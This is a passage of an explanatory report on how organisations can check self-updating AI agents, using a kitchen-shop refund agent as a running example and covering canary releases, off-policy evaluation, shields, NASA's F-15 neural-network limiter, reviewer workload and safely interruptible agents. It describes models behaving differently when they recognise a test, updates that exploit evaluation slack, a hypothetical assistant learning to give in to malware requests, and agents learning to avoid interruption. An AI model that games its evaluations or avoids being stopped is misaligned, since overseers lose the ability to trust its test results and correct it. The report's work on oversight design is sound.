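The same lesson can reach an agent's actions by several routes. Liu and colleagues found that OpenClaw agents kept what they learned on Moltbook in six forms: the current context, new text files, logs, changes to program code, the instruction file and skill files. Restoring the instruction file might therefore leave the same lesson in a skill file. Even if the kitchen shop finds and removes every copy of its agent's lesson about kettles, that won't undo the refunds it has already paid.

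## Can a change be checked before it takes effect?

An organisation can choose how much to check a lesson before the system uses it. The strictest option is to allow no learning while the system is in service, and the loosest is to accept every lesson automatically and remove the bad ones later. Looser options let the system use good lessons sooner, but more of the checking happens after the change has reached customers.

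### From no learning to automatic release

A fixed system needs no update checks between releases. To keep its refund agent fixed, the kitchen shop must freeze the weights and make the agent's memory, saved tools and standing instructions read-only. The drawback is that the agent slowly goes out of date.

A slightly looser arrangement lets the system learn but treats everything it learns as a proposal, as in the reviewed refund agent. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) applies this to whole agents. A separate release pipeline runs the current version, collects the symptoms of its failures and builds a single candidate to replace it, so the agent no longer improves itself. The test for promoting the candidate focuses on cases that pass in one version and fail in the other, which an average score can hide. If a new refund agent correctly handles 40 of 1,000 test complaints that the old one got wrong,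 but mishandles 30 that the old one got right, its score rises by one percentage point even though 30 customers would be worse off.

In shadow mode, the changed system runs beside the live one and receives the same inputs, but it only records what it would have done. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a shadow-mode test in a system where several agents share work. The program being tested was meant to warn when an agent claimed too early that it had finished a task. Over 2,044 samples, it agreed with the system's rules in 98.6% of the cases that allowed a comparison. But it also raised 518 warnings, and only two matched a claim that the system actually blocked. If the program had been able to stop work, it would have held up the other 516 claims without a confirmed reason. Nguyen and Tran kept it advisory, with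 no power to block claims.

Shadow mode can't show how people would respond to the new system. Suppose the old refund agent asks a customer to send back a kettle, but the new one would have paid at once. The shop can't find out whether the customer, if paid at once, would have come back the next week with a second complaint. It sees only the outcomes of the old agent's decisions, so when the two agents disagree, it can't see what the new agent's decision would have led to.

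The shop can get those outcomes only by letting the new version act, but it can limit the damage by starting with a small share of cases, which engineers call a canary release. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a recommendation that a new version go through replay of old cases, a closed test environment, a canary release and independent review before wider release, with criteria for rolling back. The survey also notes that a version of an agent can include its prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies, so a shop that records only which model it used may not know what it released.

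Suppose that 1,000 shops run the refund agent, each with 20 conversations a day, and that a new version makes a costly mistake in one conversation in 2,000. Somebody finds the mistake after 30 days, while going through the accounts. By then, the new version has made it about 300 times if it was released to all the shops, and about three times if it was released to only ten. But the small release helps only if the company waits before releasing the version to the other shops. After one day, the ten shops have handled 200 conversations, and there is a 90% chance that none of them contained the mistake.

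In the loosest form of checking, software tests each update, releases it if it passes, and restores the previous version if it later performs badly. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a case study in which a fixed rule determines whether each version of a multi-agent system is promoted, held or rolled back. The rule uses five measures, which cover both the content of the answers and signals such as response time. It caught severe deterioration early in the case study. Such a rule always produces the same result from the same measurements, but it can't respond to a harm that none of its five measures covers.

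Rollback also needs a complete earlier state to return to, and for a self-updating agent that state includes its notes, tools and instructions as well as its weights. In Nguyen and Tran's system, an operator reviews every proposed rollback. Their records contain no real rollback, so Nguyen and Tran can't say how well the procedure works.

### Why test results expire

A test result applies to the system as it was when tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers confirm that CodeBot refuses to write malware. It then updates its weights according to how satisfied its users are. Some users argue when it refuses, and many of them are real security professionals or developers who are merely annoyed. CodeBot learns that giving in usually satisfies them, and over thousands of conversations it refuses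 less often. The original test results no longer describe how it responds to malware requests, even though nobody attacked it and there was never a "new version" to send back to the testers.

CodeBot is hypothetical, and according to the Oxford post, the leading models don't yet learn this way at scale. But Shao and colleagues' programming agent changed in a similar way. Its memories of ordinary software repairs made it refuse far fewer malicious requests.

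How quickly a result expires depends on how much each update can change. Suppose that tests show a system doing some harmful thing in at most a fraction $p_0$ of cases, and that no update can raise this fraction by more than $\varepsilon$. After $k$ updates, the most that anyone can still promise is

$$p_k \le p_0 + k\,\varepsilon$$

If $p_0$ is 1 in 10,000 and $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of that, the promised limit doubles after ten updates, which takes ten hours for a system that updates hourly. The Oxford post suggests similar limits on drift, with a new evaluation whenever the system has moved too far from its tested state. But $\varepsilon$ is hard to find. An engineer can often work out the largest effect of changing one number in a payment program, but nobody can reliably do this for a note in an agent's memory or a change to its weights. The sudden loss of safety in Shao and colleagues'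 simulated service agent suggests that the largest effect may be substantial.

Test results for a fixed system can also become outdated, because its surroundings change. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) simulates 12 months in which a medical model predicts patients' risk of an outcome whose frequency gradually changes. The model's score for ranking patients by risk stays at about 0.83 throughout. But after the fourth month its predicted probabilities move away from the true ones, and the average error rises from 0.02 to 0.12. Although the example is constructed, it shows why repeating a test isn't always enough, since a hospital that repeated only the ranking test would approve the model every month.

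Testing after every update creates another problem if the system learns from its tests. The Oxford post describes how a model might come to recognise formal, systematic questions as typical of an evaluation and behave more cautiously in response. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because caution has worked well in such conversations before, but the test then measures only how the system behaves during tests.

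Testers can avoid this by testing a copy and then deleting it, but the learner still gets information from the verdicts. If 20 useless changes each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, one will pass on average. A system that keeps whatever passes and builds on it will gradually collect changes that suit the test. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) addresses this for a frozen language model that proposes changes to the program around it, and warns that the proposals may exploit any statistical slack in the test. It also notes that an accepted change alters the conditions under which the system will judge that same change.

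### Testing a new policy on old records

Most organisations have plenty of records of what their old version did, and under some conditions they can use these to estimate how well a new version would do without letting it act. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh showed in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015) how to compute a minimum level of performance that the new version will very probably exceed. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), they turned this into a rule for releasing updates.

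Let $\tau$ be the record of one case, with situations $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, and let $R(\tau)$ be a score between 0 and 1 for how well it went. The old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ produced the records, and the shop wants to know the average score of $\pi_{\text{new}}$. Each record gets a weight, which is how many times likelier the new policy was to take those actions:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

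The average of the weighted scores over all $n$ records estimates the new policy's performance:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\tau_i)\,R(\tau_i)$$

An estimate can be too high by luck, so the method subtracts a margin that grows with the spread $\hat\sigma$ of the weighted scores and shrinks with the number of records:

$$L = \hat\rho - t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

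Here $\delta$ is the risk of error that the shop accepts, and $t$ is a number from a standard statistical table, about 1.65 when $\delta$ is 5% and there are many records. The shop releases the new policy only if the lower bound $L$ is at least as high as the current policy's performance.

In an invented example, the shop has 1,000 records of complaints about kettles. It scores a case as 1, a success, if the refund was justified and the customer still shops there three months later, and as 0 otherwise.

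| Decision | Chance under old policy | Chance under new policy | Weight | Records | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund at once | 20% | 60% | 3 | 200 | 160 |
| Ask for the kettle first | 80% | 40% | 0.5 | 800 | 480 |

The old policy succeeded in 640 of 1,000 cases, a rate of 0.64. The estimate for the new one is (160 × 3 + 480 × 0.5)/1,000 = 0.72. The weighted scores have a standard deviation of about 1.02, so the lower bound is 0.72 − 1.65 × 1.02/√1,000 ≈ 0.67. This is above 0.64, so the shop releases the update. With only 100 records in the same proportions, the estimate would still be 0.72 but the lower bound would be 0.55, so the shop would keep the old policy.

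The method fails when the new policy often does things that the old one rarely did. Suppose the old policy gave an immediate refund in only 1 case in 1,000, and the new one would do so in 60%. The weight for an immediate refund is then 0.6/0.001 = 600, and the 1,000 records contain about one such case. If that case went well, the estimate is about 0.84, and if it went badly, about 0.24. Because the estimate is so uncertain, the bound is about −0.15 even if the case went well, which is lower than the worst possible score. The shop therefore keeps the old policy, and would do so however good the new one was.

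If the old policy *never* took an action, the records contain nothing to weight. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) therefore requires, for unbiased estimates, that the old policy could have taken every action open to the new one. When scores can't fall below zero, leaving out an action makes the new policy look worse than it is, which is the safer error. If a shop recorded its losses as negative scores, the new policy would look better than it is, because a double refund that no agent had ever tried would appear to cost nothing.

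Long tasks make this worse because the ratios multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten actions, the weight is $2^{10}$, or 1,024. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reduces the problem by combining the records with a model's predictions. In a simulated driving task, the combined method approved larger changes than weighting alone and was about as safe. However, most of the candidates were good, which favours any method that approves more. Another option is to make the old policy sometimes act at random. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) found random policies easy to evaluate when random choices had produced the records. For the refund agent, this would mean paying some customers at random so that the shop could test later updates.

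Thomas and colleagues' program uses a fifth of the records to find a candidate policy and the rest to test it. If no candidate passes, the program returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place. In simulations of three problems, one of which used a large company's advertising data, the allowed error rate was 5%, and the program wrongly approved a policy in less than 0.6% of trials. In one of these problems, it needed between about 50 and 900 records to guarantee an improvement, depending on the statistical assumptions.

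The guarantee assumes that the future resembles the past, so it doesn't cover fraudsters attracted by the new refunds. The risk of error also applies to each update separately, so the bound on the total risk grows as a system keeps learning. The 2015 paper put the chance of at least one bad release over many rounds at no more than $2\delta$, but *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to $k\delta$ for $k$ rounds. With $\delta$ at 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer guarantees anything, which takes less than a day for a system that updates hourly.

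### The cost of certainty

An average score is a poor measure of rare harms. If the agent sends a customer's address to a stranger in one conversation out of 10,000, the average hardly changes. To detect such a harm, the shop needs to run many trials and look for the harm itself.

Suppose that the harm occurs with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ trials contain no harm is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $p$, the shop needs enough clean trials to make this chance at most 5%:

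$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

It takes about 30,000 trials with no harm to support the claim that the chance of harm is below 1 in 10,000 per trial. If one harm occurs, it takes about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

At 30,000 trials per update, a system that updates every hour would need 720,000 trials a day. If a person spends two minutes on each trial, reviewing one update takes 1,000 hours. Since the next update arrives an hour later, keeping up would require 1,000 people reviewing at all times.

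A program can review trials much faster, but people still have to check its false alarms. If it wrongly flags one harmless trial in 1,000, each update produces 30 false alarms, which take an hour to check at two minutes each. One person could just keep up if the program misses nothing. The shop can also switch from hourly to daily updates, which cuts the work by a factor of 24 but delays acting on each lesson by up to a day.

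Local lessons are especially hard to test this way. A shop with 20 conversations a day would need about four years to collect 30,000 real ones, and the kettle would be out of production by then. A check must therefore allow for the result that there isn't enough evidence. *RubricWorld* (2026), a method for revising an AI grader's instructions, tests each revision on answers that it hasn't used before. If the sample is too small to establish the required bound even in the best case, it marks the revision as unsupported and keeps the old instructions.

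For a long series of updates, the shop must also divide its permitted risk of error among all the tests. *SGM* (2025) gives the whole series one budget $\delta$ and each test $k$ a share $\alpha_k$, with

$$\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \dots \le \delta$$

If each test's chance of accepting a bad update stays within its share of $\delta$, the chance of ever accepting one is at most $\delta$, however many updates there are. Later shares must be small, but the number of trials needed grows slowly. With $\delta$ at 5% and shares of $\alpha_k = \delta/(k(k+1))$, the 24th update needs about 94,000 clean trials and the 1,000th about 168,000, compared with 30,000 for a single test at 5%. The guarantee holds only while the scoring, the test conditions and everything else about the system stay the same between updates, so it can also fail when the world changes.

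*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) objects that such strict control can block useful updates. Its method controls an error rate across rounds, tolerates small losses, and uses a language model to make the tests less strict for promising candidates. The paper reports an average gain of 24.84 percentage points, the highest of the methods it compares, but this performance gain doesn't show how often rare harms get through. The small losses can also add up. If each update may be half a point worse than the version before it, 40 updates can lose 20 points without failing a test. Also comparing every candidate with a fixed early version would reveal this decline.

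### Approving lessons and approving updates

Besides counting trials, a supervisor can judge a change by reading it, and may see in ten seconds what is wrong with "refund cracked kettles at once". Nguyen and Tran's system relies on people for this. Its software learns separately from the tasks in progress, turning reviews of past work and records of broken rules into candidate lessons, such as a correction, a hint or a procedure for a type of task. Each lesson remains a candidate until a person promotes it. Raw logs and unreviewed notes go into an archive and aren't put directly into any agent's context. That rule would have stopped the self-updating refund agent's kettle note before it affected a second customer.

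The study gives little evidence about how well this works. In 1,791 of 1,800 recorded checks with a known result, the system accepted an agent's claim that it had finished a task, but only 17 of the recorded events came from real production use. Nguyen and Tran acknowledge this and don't claim that the lessons improved anything. Human review would probably also have let through the harmless-looking memories that made Zhao and colleagues' agents less safe.

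Nguyen and colleagues, in their survey of humanoid robots, propose approving updates instead of single actions. A robot adjusts its limbs many times a second, so no person could approve each movement. The survey therefore separates a fast loop, in which the robot acts and its software stays the same, from a slow loop of hours to months, in which the robot may change. A proposed update must pass four checks:

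1. A limit on its size, so that people can notice and reverse a mistake.
2. A trial in a simulator or in a learned model of the robot's world.
3. A check that no protected skill, such as catching its balance, has become worse, however much the update improves everything else.
4. A comparison of the robot's goals with what its operator and users want.

People can also pause the learning, restore an earlier state, and mark parts of the robot that no update may change. They can still do these things after an update has taken effect.

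The size limit can depend on how accurate the robot's internal model is. After a technician replaces the robot's gripper, the model still describes the old one, so at first the limit should allow only small changes to how the robot grasps. It can loosen as the robot gains experience with the new gripper. A similar mismatch can undermine the second check, because a simulator that doesn't model a worn joint may approve an update that makes the real robot fall.

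This is only a proposal, and the survey found no humanoid robot that enforces the check on protected skills. It also notes that robot safety standards assume fixed behaviour, which leaves the legal approval of later changes unclear.

A fixed set of checks may also become less suitable as the system improves. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that learning procedures designed by people hold agents back, and that agents should take over more decisions about what and how to learn. It cites evidence that self-improvement stalls when an agent's ability to produce answers outgrows its ability to judge them. That is a reason to revise the checks from time to time, but a poor reason to let the agent approve its own updates, since its judgement has fallen behind. The paper also calls for oversight that develops along with the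 agent.

### Parts that may change and parts that may not

Checking is easier if an update can't change the parts that matter most. The Oxford post suggests requiring developers to separate stable components, which hold the safety behaviour, from "plastic" ones, which learn. This kind of separation is ordinary engineering outside a neural network. The humanoid survey describes a robot that chooses where to put its feet with a planner built on explicit physical rules, while a learned component adjusts the choice. The robot crossed a beam 20 centimetres wide 20 times without failing, and engineers can inspect the planner whatever the learned component does.

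Weights resist this separation because the same numbers serve many purposes. A network has no marked group of weights for refusing malware that a developer could lock while the rest learn to program. Adding a small module and freezing the original weights solves only part of the problem. In a common design, a layer of the network turns an input $x$ into

$$y = (W_0 + \Delta W)\,x$$

where $W_0$ holds the original weights and $\Delta W$ the learned change. The developer can freeze $W_0$ completely, but the module still alters $y$ for every input that $\Delta W$ doesn't turn into zero, including inputs that ask for malware. Removing $\Delta W$ restores the original layer exactly. Until then, the old weights are intact but the old behaviour may not be.

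The same thing can happen without any change to the weights, as it did in Shao and colleagues' workflow experiment. A team that keeps one component fixed still has to retest the whole system whenever something around that component changes.

The Oxford post describes a hope that researchers will eventually be able to look inside the network after each update and check whether the mechanisms behind refusal are still there. If about 50 internal features produced the refusals, checking those would be much quicker than trying thousands of requests, and might reveal damage before the behaviour changed. But present methods describe a network at one moment, and according to the post, researchers have no mature way to follow a mechanism through repeated updates. For now, the parts a shop can most reliably keep fixed are outside the network, such as the rule in its payment software that holds every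 refund above 50 euros for a clerk.

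## Can the action be checked instead?

The rule that holds refunds above 50 euros is an action check, so it would not need retesting even if the agent rewrote its memory every minute. This is a great advantage for a system that learns quickly, because an organisation can let the learning run freely and limit only what the system may do. A program can enforce the limit if somebody can describe the danger in advance. Otherwise a person has to judge each action, which takes time.

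### A trusted controller in reserve

In a design called run-time assurance, a learning controller that nobody fully trusts normally runs the machine, with a simpler, thoroughly tested controller as a backup. A monitor compares the machine's state with a safety boundary and switches to the backup when the machine gets too close.

How close is too close depends on how long the machine takes to stop. Suppose that a drone must stay below 120 metres. It climbs at up to $v = 5$ metres per second, the monitor checks it once a second, and the trusted controller can slow the climb by $b = 2.5$ metres per second every second. At height $h$, the learning controller may keep control for another second only if

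$$h + v \cdot 1 + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le 120$$

The second term is how far the drone can climb before the next check, and the third is how far it climbs while braking. At 107 metres the sum is 107 + 5 + 5 = 117, so the learning controller continues. A second later, the drone is at 112 metres and the sum is 122, so the monitor switches controllers and the drone levels off at 117 metres. The monitor checks only the sum, so it switches even if there was a good reason to climb.

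### Shields

A shield blocks individual actions and otherwise leaves the learner in control. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield automatically from a formal safety rule and a rough model of the learner's surroundings.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The learner opens and closes the inlet valve and is trained to save energy, but it isn't given the relationship between the heater's consumption and the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw off up to 1 litre per second.

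Suppose the tank contains 95 litres, the valve is closed, and the learner chooses to open it. In the worst case, 2 litres per second flow in for three seconds while nobody uses any water, which would bring the level to 101. The shield therefore replaces "open" with "closed". At 93 litres the worst case is 99, so the shield would allow the same choice.

To find such thresholds, the method treats control as a game in which the surroundings always make the worst move that the model allows. Let $W$ be the set of states from which the system can stay safe forever, however the surroundings behave. If $g$ is the current state of the game, $l$ the latest reading and $\delta(g,l,a)$ the state that follows action $a$, then the permitted actions are

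$$\text{allowed}(g,l) = \{\,a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W\,\}$$

This rule accounts for later consequences. A car heading for a cliff leaves $W$ long before the edge, at the last point where braking would still help. The game for the water tank has 602 states, and an ordinary computer produced the shield in under a second.

Limiting the actions did not harm learning in the experiments. In a simulation of a car driving around a block, the unshielded learner was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. In the water tank, Q-learning and Sarsa found the best policy with or without a shield, but found it sooner with one. However, these were small simulations whose designers knew how the environment worked.

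The guarantee depends on the model. If a worn valve let in 3 litres per second, the shield would still permit opening it at 93 litres, and the tank would overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs an approximate model of what is unsafe, but they argue that this is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the situation.

### Neural networks in flight

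In 2006 NASA test pilots flew a modified F-15 fighter with a control system that learned during flight and was meant to make damaged aircraft easier to fly. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, reports the results. The team simulated damage by freezing one of the stabilators, the movable tail surfaces that control pitch and help to control roll. In other tests they changed how the canards, small wings near the front, responded to the aircraft's angle, which made the aircraft less stable.

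Three neural networks did the learning, one each for roll, pitch and yaw. They worked from the difference between how the aircraft responded and how it should have responded to the pilot's commands. Each added a correction to the conventional system's commands:

$$U_{ad} = W^{\top} B_a$$

Here $B_a$ combines sensor readings and control commands, and $W$ now stands for the network's weights, which changed during flight to reduce the error. With one stabilator frozen, a pilot noticed a clear improvement after about 30 seconds of formation flying. The recorded weights had changed significantly by then.

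No person could have approved these updates as they happened, so the safety of the flights depended on limiting the commands. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes how the engineers did this. The failure they feared most was a hardover, in which a network suddenly commands a control surface to move a long way and stay there. The networks ran on a research computer with no backup. The safety monitors ran in the aircraft's flight control computers, so the networks' learning could not change them.

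One monitor compared the aircraft's motion with a table of limits. The pilot could choose between two sets, some of which were:

| Quantity | Narrower set | Wider set |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 15,000 to 35,000 feet | 15,000 to 35,000 feet |
| Angle of attack | −4° to 12° | −4° to 12° |
| Bank angle | −90° to 90° | −180° to 180° |
| Roll rate, per second | −75° to 75° | −300° to 300° |
| Normal acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |

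If any quantity left its range, the system switched off the networks' corrections and returned to conventional control. In simulation, the monitor acted too late during a pitch hardover. It disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the acceleration to about 10.5 g. During a roll hardover, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor did not disengage the network.

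The engineers therefore added a "floating limiter", which monitors the networks' commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond:

1. It keeps a window around each network's command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move.
2. The window drifts slowly after the command, so a network can still build up the large, steady correction that a frozen stabilator requires.
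3. If a command keeps moving in one direction and reaches the edge of the window, the limiter slows it to the speed of the drift. It also starts a timer and signals the network to stop learning.
4. If the command stays at the edge for 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the aircraft returns to conventional control.

A command outside a wider fixed range immediately disengaged the networks, and the pilot could also disengage them by hand in three ways. The simulated hardovers reached only about 2.3 g with the floating limiter.

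The engineers tested the limiter against the worst command, a hardover, so they did not have to predict what the networks would learn. They simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting the hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. They did not fly conditions in which the predicted load exceeded 80% of the design limit, unless further analysis showed that the simulated pilot inputs had partly caused the high load.

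The limiter had its own drawbacks. In some simulations of the most severe failures, it disengaged the networks almost as soon as they were switched on. The team also ruled out testing larger stabilator failures in flight, because a sudden return to conventional control would have jolted the aircraft too much. The trusted controller has to handle whatever situation it takes over, and the conventional controller had not learned to fly the damaged aircraft.

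John Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, reported that very aggressive pilot inputs caused the only safety disengagements the team observed. Because the networks behaved well, the evidence about hardovers comes from simulation.

Staying within the limits did not guarantee that the aircraft flew well. The pilots rated its handling on a scale from 1, the best, to 10. With the canard fault, one pilot's rating for precise tracking of another aircraft in a 3 g turn improved from 3 to 2 when the networks were learning. With a stabilator frozen 2 degrees from its normal position, the other pilot's rating for precise pitch control in the same task worsened from 2.5 to 6. Bosworth says that adapting to the frozen stabilator made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. He noted that the pilot's adaptation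 and the system's interacted. An aircraft can become harder to fly in this way while staying within its limits, so a table of flight limits isn't the right tool to detect the problem.

### Why refunds are harder than altitude

Altitude suits an automatic limit because instruments can measure it, the permitted range is known before take-off, and a tested controller can take over. Refunds are harder to check. A refund of 35 euros is right only if the kettle was cracked, but the payment software records just the amount. Blocking every wrong refund would require assessing the photographs, the customer and the shop's policy, which is the job the shop gave the agent. Messages are also hard to check, because a short, polite message can still be false.

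The shop can still limit something it can measure, such as daily refunds. If its payment software caps refunds at 300 euros a day, no lesson the agent learns can cost the shop more than that in refunds. The cap would also delay legitimate claims on a day when a whole batch of kettles failed. If 1,000 shops share an agent's memory, the same lesson could cost them 300,000 euros a day together, so the company would need another cap on the total. A similar cap wouldn't work for messages, because a single message is enough to leak a customer's address.

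Timing also matters more here. The floating limiter could act a fraction of a second after a bad command because the aircraft could still recover. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* gives financial transactions, deleted data and sent communications as examples of irreversible actions. A check has to come before actions like these. Holding the action is often an acceptable fallback. For example, most customers can wait an hour for a refund.

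Checks on single actions can also miss a harm that appears only in the total. de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, give an example from lending. A program estimates an applicant's creditworthiness $\mu$, subtracts a penalty for its uncertainty $s$, and lends if the result reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mu - \lambda s \ge \tau$$

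Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, the threshold is 600, and two applicants both have an estimate of 610. One has a long credit history and an uncertainty of 5, so her score is 605 and she gets the loan. The other has a short history and an uncertainty of 15, so his score is 595 and he doesn't. A check that people with equal scores receive equal decisions would pass every time, yet people with short histories would get fewer loans even if they were just as creditworthy.

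de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose limits on such totals. For these to work, every significant action must pass through a checkpoint, the total must be measurable, and the response must come before serious harm occurs. They support the proposal with simulations and don't claim that it has worked in a bank. The need for every action to pass through a checkpoint applies to the kitchen shop as well. A cap on refunds achieves little if the agent can issue unlimited vouchers with another tool.

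### Wiener, Samuel and the speed of review

When no rule can decide, a person may have to. But Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that although people can criticise a machine's decisions in theory, a fast machine may finish before they understand what it is doing. He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react. He thought learning made the problem worse, because a machine that learns can develop strategies its makers did not foresee. He argued that if people can't interfere once the machine has started, they should be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

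One of his examples was a checkers program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel published a reply later the same year, arguing that a machine has no will and that any intentions it seems to have come from its programmer, either directly or through rules the programmer supplied. He argued that this was also true of learning, because the programmer had supplied the rules for that too.

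Samuel's point applies well to the refund agent. The agent has no wish to give money away, and its developer decided that high ratings count as success. But Wiener's argument about speed holds even if Samuel was right about everything else, because knowing where the agent's purpose came from doesn't give anyone more time to inspect a payment.

If 30 agents each act once a minute, they take 1,800 actions an hour. A reviewer who needs two minutes per action can check 30 of them, or one in 60. Reviewing them all at that pace would take 60 people, two for every agent. With only one reviewer, either the agents wait for approval and each acts once an hour, or the reviewer tries to keep up and has two seconds for each action.

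The reviewer could check only the actions that matter most. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million tool uses by agents on the company's public service and found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, the 30 agents would take about 14 irreversible actions an hour, and the reviewer would need 29 minutes to check them.

That figure probably understates the share of irreversible actions in customer service. Nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, where people can test work and undo mistakes before release. If 10% of the refund agents' actions were payments or messages, the company would need six reviewers instead of one. Anthropic also relied on its own model, Claude, to classify the actions. In practice, software would have to correctly identify the irreversible actions before the reviewer saw anything.

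### What reviewers do in practice

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action. The same study found that among people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong.

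That may well be true, but the evidence is limited. The study acknowledges that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't show how many harmful actions users stopped in time, and an approval doesn't show that the user read what they approved.

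People were also less involved in complex work. On the public service, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. Anthropic considers these figures upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The agent also worked alone for longer. Most turns in Claude Code lasted less than a minute, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

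Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval of every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells agents and benefits from fewer such rules, but the reviewer calculation supports its conclusion as far as volume is concerned. Anthropic's alternative is to keep people in a position to intervene, which suits programming better than payments. A user who interrupts Claude Code can usually discard the bad code, but a clerk who interrupts the refund agent can't recover a refund it has already paid.

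Even people who do look can be too ready to agree. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was right, but in only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. A clerk asked "refund 35 euros, approve?" is in a similar position, because she sees the agent's answer before she has thought about the case.

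Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to review well. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that helps doctors find growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after. This was an observational study, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the decline. But the doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months. At the kitchen shop, a clerk who has approved the agent's refunds for a year may become worse at recognising a suspicious photograph. Having her decide some cases before she sees the agent's answer would keep her in practice and show how often she disagrees with it.

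### Learning from being stopped

A system can learn from having its actions blocked, so the designer of an action check has to decide what it should learn. When NASA's limiter holds back a command, it also signals the network to stop learning. Otherwise, the network might presumably treat the aircraft's weak response as further damage and issue stronger commands.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to train a learner when a shield replaces its unsafe action. The software can punish the learner for the action it chose, which teaches it to choose differently. Or it can credit that action with the reward for the safe replacement, but the learner may then keep choosing the unsafe action indefinitely. The shield must stay in place after training either way, because even a punished learner's final policy may include unsafe actions.

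A system that a person can stop may also learn to avoid being stopped. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute studied this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more important job of fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot outdoors and brings it in. The robot therefore gets less reward from outdoor work and may learn to stay inside, which nobody intended.

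They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns the policy that would be best without them. An interruption, in their account, temporarily replaces the agent's policy $\pi$ with another, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, such as "return to the warehouse". The robot's actual behaviour is then a mixture:

$$\pi^{\text{actual}}(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

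Here $I(s)$ is the chance that the person calls for an interruption in situation $s$, and $\theta_t$ is the chance that the interruption takes effect, which rises towards 1 over time.

An example with invented numbers shows why Q-learning passes this test and Sarsa fails it. Fetching a box is worth 10 points, sorting indoors is worth 6, and an interrupted trip is worth 0. The person interrupts half of the trips. As on the cliff, Q-learning counts only the best next action, which here is fetching a box, so its estimate for going outside is 10 no matter how many trips are interrupted. Sarsa counts the action the robot actually takes next, which half the time is returning to the warehouse, so its estimate settles at about 5 and the robot stays indoors for the 6 points.

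A small change fixes Sarsa. When someone interrupts the robot, the software also samples an action from the robot's own policy and uses the value of that action in the update. The robot still obeys the interruption but no longer learns that going outside is a bad idea.

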